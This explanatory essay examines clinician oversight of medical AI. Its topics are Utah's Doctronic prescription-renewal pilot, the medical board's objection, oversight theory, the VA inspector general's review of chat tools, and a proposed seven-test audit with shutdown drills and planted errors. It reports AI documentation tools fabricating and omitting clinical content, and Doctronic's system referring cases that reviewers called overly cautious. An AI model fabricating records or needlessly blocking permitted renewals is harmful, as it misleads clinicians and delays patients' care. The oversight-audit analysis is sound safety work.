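A physician was still approving every renewal in the Doctronic system about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although Fortune (2026) had described the system in January as prescribing with "no doctor required." The published results therefore can't show what happens when no physician checks renewals first.

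Those results, released in May, cover the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the system. This extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

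The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that her kidneys were getting worse, the AI and the physician might both miss the problem and approve a blood thinner at a dose that was no longer safe. Her health record might reveal the problem. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to such records.

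The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 69% of those referrals and called the rest overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who faced a needless delay, but the system might also approve some cases that it now refers correctly. The company should check for this before physicians stop approving each renewal.

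If the system reached the final stage with the same performance and issued 1,000 renewals in a month, two physicians in a row would have wanted more information before approving about 30 of them. A 5% sample would include one or two of those 30. Little of the first stage's protection would therefore remain, although this isn't an estimate of harm, because a physician can want more information about a drug that wouldn't hurt the patient.

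The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. An outside team that tried to break the system had found potential weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later stages. It has since started an independent review, which should be more informative than the company's own figures.

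### Who can stop it

A pharmacist or patient can send any renewal to a physician. The AI policy office or Doctronic can end the program at any time, for any reason.

The state's medical licensing board has no such power. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the program only after launch, and strongly recommended suspending it immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Officials refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They pointed out that the board is advisory and invited it to help review the data.

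The refusal was defensible on safety grounds, but the board objected to the plan itself as well as its first stage. The agreement allowed the later stages to begin even if nearly every member objected.

The board has gained some influence since then. The state's AI policy director told Fierce Healthcare that his office had formed a joint working group with the board. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board list one drug as removed from the program. Pharmacists thus have authority over individual cases, and clinicians on the board can advise, but the state and the company have authority over the tool.

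### Whether approving a protocol is an exercise of clinical authority

Hospitals already let clinicians approve a protocol instead of each act. Under a standing order, a nurse can give a flu vaccine to any patient who meets set criteria without asking a doctor each time, because the doctors who wrote the order have already made that decision for all such patients. On this view, an AI protocol is a standing order that software carries out, and clinicians do more good by setting its limits carefully than by glancing at 60 drafts a day and approving them.

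In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If a clinic works that way, a system that asks every patient about side effects and other drugs could be more careful than the doctor it replaces. Doctronic has an interest in this argument, but a hospital could test it by comparing the system with the hospital's existing renewals rather than with an ideal doctor.

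The Utah board disagrees, arguing that every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making, and that patients who keep refilling without them may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the board is right, no protocol can replace that judgment, because it must reflect the individual patient's condition at each refill. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

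That seems too strong for a vitamin D refill and more convincing for a blood thinner. The standing-order comparison is also weak in one respect, because a nurse about to give a vaccine can see that the patient looks ill and stop, even if the order doesn't mention it. Doctronic's software receives mainly what the patient types or photographs, so its protocol has to cover more of what could go wrong.

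It is also harder to tell who is responsible. Utah has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal when she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, her name could be on prescriptions that she never saw before they went out. It would be unfair to punish her for those, but then the patient learns very little from her name about who made the decision. Patients can still sue Doctronic. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't worked out whether the company would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does.

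Mello views the pilot fairly favorably. The Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of her work, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the staged review and automatic referral of complex cases.

The limits can also widen quickly. Doctronic may not start a new drug, but within nine months of Doctronic's launch, Utah had authorized Nolla Health's system to do so. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state's three newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Starting with acne creams is cautious, but choosing a treatment is one of the tasks that *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* says should never be delegated.

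The case for delegation is strongest where there is no clinician to do the work. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. It is designed to work with no trained reader on site. Requiring a doctor to read every X-ray could leave many people unscreened. But Brown and Yamoah also report that patients aren't told about the AI and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They want every such system to let patients get one. A clinic could provide human checks for disputed results without having a radiologist read every image.

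Approving a protocol is a use of clinical authority only if the clinicians asked to approve it can refuse it, see how it performs and withdraw it. Utah's medical board could not refuse or withdraw the Doctronic protocol, so the state exercised that authority, with advice from doctors.

A hospital that wants software to answer some patient messages without review could give its clinicians more power than Utah did. Its doctors and nurses could vote on a short list of permitted subjects, such as appointment times and how long to fast before a blood test, and exclude any message that mentions a symptom. Each doctor could withdraw her own patients. The permission could expire after six months unless the clinicians renewed it after seeing the results of the random checks.

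## How to tell working oversight from a statement of principles

A hospital that gives its clinicians real power over AI tools should be able to prove it. A board member or inspector who asks for proof will often receive a policy sentence like this invented one:

> AI supports clinical judgment and does not replace it. A qualified clinician remains in control of every decision.

It is hard to object to this, partly because it leaves so much open:

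- which tools it covers;
- which clinician is in control, and whether a nurse needs a physician's permission to disagree;
- whether control means rejecting one recommendation or stopping the tool;
- whether the clinician has the information and time to notice a mistake;
- what happens to her if she rejects advice that turns out to be right;
- who has to act when she reports a fault.

The sentence may be right about who is legally responsible but wrong about who has control. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that drafts visit notes, warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight. Clinicians may have to answer for text they didn't fully write. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for a related problem, where the law may apply to a tool but either it is unclear who must monitor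 and correct it or the people responsible don't do so.

A statement of principle is no evidence that anyone oversees a hospital's AI tools, because the hospital can adopt one before it buys any tools and never change it, however the tools perform. The statement still has some value, since a nurse can quote it to a manager who tells her to obey an alert.

### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues call their four conditions for effective oversight causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert meets them if she can decline the protocol, knows enough to recognize a mistake, can carry out her decision and wants to prevent harm. Exhaustion can undermine self-control, and so can monitoring so dull that attention drifts. A conflicting duty can undermine intentions, as when a manager who oversees a discharge tool is also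 under orders to empty beds.

Because all four are necessary, good training can't make up for a stop button that doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a hospital can't fairly blame a nurse for failing to stop a tool unless it gave her the power and knowledge to do so.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding levels. At the first level, people take over when the tool fails, for example by screening for sepsis by hand. At the second, they also catch the tool's mistakes. At the third, they rely on the tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so people and tool together may do better than either alone. A hospital that says its clinicians are in control should specify which level it means,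 because each requires different evidence.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Ben Green, a critic of rules that rely on human oversight, analyzed 41 policy documents from around the world. As Sterz and colleagues summarize the criticism, people often supervise AI badly, and requiring them to do it may make a flawed system look acceptable. A hospital might reject a diagnostic tool that is wrong one time in five, then accept it because a doctor will check every answer. If she misses most of the errors, the requirement has helped a bad tool reach patients and given people someone to blame. Asking her to check the tool is also ironic, since hospitals often buy such tools to make up for doctors' mistakes.

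Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before any rule depends on their doing so.

Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They point to cases where operators caught automated systems' errors, and to research on designs that make this easier. In one design, the software offers a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The software acts alone if the set contains only one answer; otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. The result is only a partial reply to Green, because accuracy improved when the software restricted the person's choices, and a nurse who has noticed a dialysis catheter may need an answer that isn't in the set.

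Abolishing oversight rules would not remove bad tools from hospitals either, and it would give nurses even less basis for rejecting the tools' recommendations. Green's demand for evidence is the more useful part of his argument. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors should have to test whether they do.

### What surveys and inspections have found

Surveys show that many American hospitals test their AI tools, but show little about how much power clinicians have over those tools. Hussein and colleagues say that about two-thirds of hospitals using predictive models check them for accuracy and half check them for bias, slightly higher shares than in the research that Palmieri and colleagues cite. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their tools at all after launch. That figure is probably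 the share that Chang and colleagues found monitoring all or most of their tools, since 79% monitored at least some.

A hospital could truthfully say it tests every tool even if no nurse can stop one. The answers also come from the hospitals themselves.

An inspection can go further. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large health system for veterans, and its Office of Inspector General investigates it independently. The office's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools that VA staff are allowed to use with patient information. Inspectors found 135 prompts on an internal site where staff shared them. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting clinical notes.

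The department had classed another tool, which listens to visits and drafts notes, as high-impact, so it required testing before launch, ongoing monitoring, staff training and human oversight. It required none of this for the chat tools, although staff were using them for similar work. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the output. One said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." This approach was partly a response to federal guidance that agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but the same guidance requires safeguards in proportion to risk.

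The inspectors then searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The tools may have caused no harm, but the department had no way to know. The reporting form had no category for AI, nobody could tell which notes a chat tool had written, and a safety manager might file an AI error under the injury it caused.

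The inspectors identified a risk but no injured patients, and the department was already fixing some of the problems when they published. After an earlier warning in January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the department included its patient safety center in AI governance and planned an AI category for the reporting form. It aims to finish its guidance and safeguards by April 2027. The inspectors had used one of the chat tools in their own work, but with prompts that colleagues had reviewed and tested, and checked its output against the original documents.

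*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) briefly summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch. Yesil concludes that clinician oversight ends once the software goes live.

That conclusion goes too far, because researchers writing about a model's accuracy may not mention who oversees it. Even if the 12 were a random sample of published studies, up to about 22% of all such studies could report continuing oversight. Yesil doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen. El Arab and colleagues found some published monitoring of tools in live use, but monitoring doesn't necessarily give clinicians any power. A safer conclusion is that researchers rarely describe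 what clinicians are allowed to do after launch, so an auditor has to find out.

### An audit in seven tests

The tests below are a proposal. The auditor could be a board member, an outside inspector or a clinician from another department, as long as she had no part in buying or running the AI tools. The pass and fail marks are examples, which a hospital should adapt and finalize before the audit begins. A result between the two counts as partial.

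| Test | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Trace five tools | Each has a current owner, a review in the past year and a record of who approved its last change | Two or more lack a current owner or a review since launch |
| Count refusals and changes | Clinicians' objections changed or stopped some proposals | The committee approved dozens of proposals exactly as submitted |
| Follow ten reports | At least eight led to a decision that the reporter heard about | Fewer than five led to any decision, or staff have reported nothing |
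| Compare review times | Staff have as much time as a careful check takes | They have less than half of it |
| Hold a stop drill | Staff on shift stop the tool within its time limit, and every ward switches to the substitute | Nobody on shift can stop it |
| Interview 12 staff | At least ten know how to override and report, and would do both | Four or more expect punishment, or think they need permission that the policy doesn't require |
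| Plant 20 errors | The result is consistent with the catch rate the hospital relies on | The result rules that rate out |

### Checking the records

The auditor should draw the five tools from a list she compiles herself, because a forgotten tool won't be on the hospital's own inventory. She can use purchasing records, the models switched on in the health record system and what ward staff say they use. If she then picks five at random, she will probably find widespread neglect but could miss it if only a few tools are affected. If 20 of a hospital's 40 tools had no current owner, there would be only a 2% chance that all five of her tools had one. If 10 had no owner, the chance would be 22%.

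A hospital can game this test by filling in the gaps the week before, though the dates on the files may reveal this. She should also ask each owner what the last review changed, since someone appointed that week is unlikely to know.

For the second test, the auditor counts the proposals that the governance committee approved, altered and refused over two years, and those that sponsors withdrew. Finding no refusals means little if there were few proposals. A committee that refuses one proposal in ten has a 28% chance of refusing none out of 12, but only a 4% chance of refusing none out of 30. Some sponsors also drop weak proposals after an informal talk with the chair, so the auditor should ask about those.

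Committees can inflate their count of altered proposals by including those with only small changes of wording. A reviewer could check by reading three altered proposals and finding out who objected and what the sponsor had to give up. If a nurse's objection led to a higher alert threshold or a smaller pilot, the committee has real power.

Someone assessing a hospital's oversight shouldn't expect to find many withdrawals of AI tools already in use. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* reviewed the work that continues after hospitals introduce AI, and found direct evidence of a permanent withdrawal in only one case. The review didn't use a representative sample, so it can't show how rare withdrawals are. A hospital that has never withdrawn a tool should still be able to explain how it would.

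The third test checks what happened to clinicians' reports. The auditor picks ten reports from the log and checks whether someone investigated each one, what they decided, whether anything changed and whether the reporter heard back. A patient safety officer can contact the reporters so that the auditor never learns their names.

This sample will not include reports that never reached the log, so she should also ask ward staff what problems they have reported and look for those in the log. A hospital can make its record look better by closing reports with a phrase such as "staff reminded to check," but if the same fault keeps coming back after a report is closed, the reminder did not fix it.

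### Checking the ward

To compare review times, the auditor needs to know how long a careful check takes. She can time a few clinicians as they check ordinary AI drafts against the patients' charts, with no other work to do. Suppose a discharge summary takes six minutes and a ward doctor has ten summaries to sign in a shift, so the doctor needs an hour. If the doctor's schedule leaves only 20 minutes, the hospital fails the test.

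A hospital that fails this test could give clinicians more time or fewer outputs to check. Baydili and colleagues suggest, for example, that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterward. AI doesn't always add to the work of review. *Hidden labor* describes a controlled German study that found no significant increase.

Hospitals can make careful checks look quicker than they usually are by timing them on simple cases. Software logs of how long each draft stayed open are also unreliable, because a doctor may have left a draft on the screen while she answered the phone. But if the log shows that most drafts were open for 15 seconds, nobody can have compared those drafts with the chart.

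For the stop drill, the auditor chooses the tool and the night. She tells only the chief medical officer and a safety lead, who stays on the ward and calls off the drill if there is a real emergency. An ordinary night nurse receives a card with the message that an alert is showing another patient's lab results. The auditor then records when the nurse reaches someone who can stop the tool, when that person stops it, when the last ward learns that it has been stopped, and when staff start using the substitute.

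Practicing on a training copy is safer, but it doesn't prove that the real switch works. To test that, the hospital could stop the real tool on one ward while extra staff screen patients by hand. The time limit for stopping a tool should depend on how fast it acts. The hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert goes off four or five times a day, so an hour's delay may be tolerable. Software that sends 3,000 messages a day without review would send 125 in that hour.

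A hospital can most easily game a shutdown drill by holding it when the software team is in the building and expecting the call. It can also count the tool as stopped when somebody phones the vendor, rather than when the tool stops.

The auditor chooses 12 staff from the shift schedule and interviews them without their managers. The group should include night staff, temporary staff and nurses still on probation, since those with the least protection are likely to fear retaliation most. The auditor should ask each person about the last time they disagreed with a tool, what they did and what happened next. Asking whether they feel in control is less useful because they may say yes out of politeness.

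Twelve interviews are enough to find a common misunderstanding. If a third of staff wrongly thought they needed permission to override an alert, 12 randomly chosen people would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one who thought so. Such interviews might have shown whether most of Melissa Beebe's colleagues at UC Davis shared her understanding of the rules.

Staff who say that the computer decides may be describing their jobs accurately. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a drone crash than participants who had a real choice. The experiment did not take place in a hospital, but an auditor who hears staff say this should check what their jobs allow them to do before recommending more training.

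Managers can coach staff or hand out cards with the right answers, but it is much harder to coach someone to describe a real disagreement in detail. Staff may also exaggerate, particularly during a labor dispute, so the auditor should check their examples against the override log. Her report should leave out anything that would identify the staff.

### Planting errors

In the last test, the hospital plants known errors in AI drafts in a training copy of the record system and counts how many the clinicians catch. Before the test, it states what share of serious errors it relies on clinicians to catch. A hospital that sets a low figure will pass more easily, but it will also have told its board what share of serious errors it expects to reach patients.

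Suppose 20 doctors each check 20 drafts at their normal pace, and 20 of the 400 drafts contain a serious error. Most doctors get one error, but some get two or none, so that no doctor can safely stop looking after finding the first. At two minutes a draft, each doctor spends 40 minutes.

If the doctors catch 14 of the 20 errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. A hospital that relied on them to catch 90% would fail, because the interval rules that out. One that relied on 80% would pass, even though its doctors might be missing half of such errors. Other scores have similarly wide intervals:

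| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

A test with 20 errors can expose a gross failure, but it can't show that doctors catch errors reliably, because doctors who caught all 20 might still miss one in six over the long run. A test with 200 errors would give a much more precise estimate, but at the same error rate the doctors would have to check 4,000 drafts, which would take 133 hours.

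The result will probably be too favorable. Doctors who know about the test will read more carefully than usual, and one draft in 20 in the test has a serious error, which may be far more than in real work. People check less when a system is nearly always right, which Sterz and colleagues note is a rational way to use limited attention. If only 1% of drafts had serious errors, the team would need 2,000 drafts to include 20 with errors.

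The auditor must also count the sound drafts that doctors wrongly changed, since a doctor who rejected every draft would catch every error.

A hospital could score well on a test of whether clinicians catch AI errors by planting only obvious ones, such as a wrong name or an impossible dose, so someone outside the tool's team should write the errors. VA OIG cites a study of AI clinical documentation in which 1.5% of output was fabricated and 44% of the fabrications were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. Major fabrications and major omissions were therefore about equally common, at roughly 0.7% and 0.6%, so a fair test should include plenty of omissions, even though they are harder to spot.

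Planted errors include only the kinds that somebody thought of. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests a way for clinicians to find other kinds. For about 1 note in 20, or one a day for a doctor with 20 daily visits, the clinician writes or dictates her own brief version before reading the AI's, then compares the two. This could reveal, for example, that the software regularly leaves out what patients say about their home lives.

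After the test, the hospital can show the doctors which errors they missed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors in training became better at finding them later. But the next test will need new errors, because the doctors may remember the old ones.

### Two hospitals, one audit

Consider two fictional hospitals, Alder and Birch. Alder has a statement of AI principles and a governance committee that meets twice a month. Birch discusses AI every three months at its quality committee. Each tells its board that clinicians are in control, and an auditor finds the following:

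| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Five tools | All have current owners, recent reviews and change records. **Pass** | Four do. The fifth, a general chatbot, has no owner. **Partial** |
| Proposals in two years | 92 submitted: 76 approved unchanged, 12 altered, 4 refused, with clinicians' objections behind several changes. **Pass** | 12 submitted: 8 approved unchanged, 2 altered after nurses objected, 2 withdrawn. **Pass** |
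| Ten reports | Six led to decisions, but only two reporters heard back. **Partial** | Eight led to decisions that the reporters heard about. **Pass** |
| Time to check a discharge summary | Six minutes needed, two available. **Fail** | Six minutes needed, five available. **Partial** |
| Stop drill, with a one-hour limit | Nobody on shift had access. The vendor stopped the tool after 3 hours 40 minutes. **Fail** | The night supervisor stopped it in 22 minutes, but one ward didn't hear until the next shift. **Partial** |
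| Twelve interviews | Seven thought they needed a physician's permission to override. The policy doesn't require it. **Fail** | Eleven knew how to override and report, and said they would. **Pass** |
| Twenty planted errors | Caught 5, after relying on 90%. **Fail** | Caught 14, after relying on 80%. **Pass** |

On the first three tests, which rely mainly on records, each hospital gets two passes and one partial. An inspector who read only documents would rate the hospitals the same, and might prefer Alder because it has more documents. They differ on the ward, where Alder fails every test and Birch fails none.

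The auditor shouldn't average the results. If the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues are all necessary, good meeting minutes can't compensate for a tool that nobody on the night shift can stop. Alder's claim that its clinicians are in control is false for the tools she tested, while Birch's claim is roughly true, though clearly not for the chatbot.

Alder's committee scrutinizes proposals before tools go live. It has refused four and altered 12, which is more than many committees could show. But its power ends once a tool is in use. It doesn't set staffing levels, manage passwords for the night shift or train nurses in what they may refuse, and nobody has told it that these things are going wrong. If its members report how many proposals they have reviewed, the board will see a busy committee and assume that the tools are under control.

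The committee approved 88 proposals in two years, and that pace may even make oversight worse. If just five of the approved tools reach a ward, and each adds 12 minutes of checking to a doctor's shift, she loses an hour. Each approval may have been reasonable on its own, but nobody added up the checking time.

Alder could give its night supervisor access to the stop switch within a day and correct the misunderstanding about permission within a few weeks. The shortage of review time will be harder to fix. A doctor with ten discharge summaries to check needs 40 more minutes per shift, so the hospital will have to hire staff, have the software draft fewer summaries, or stop claiming that a doctor checks them.
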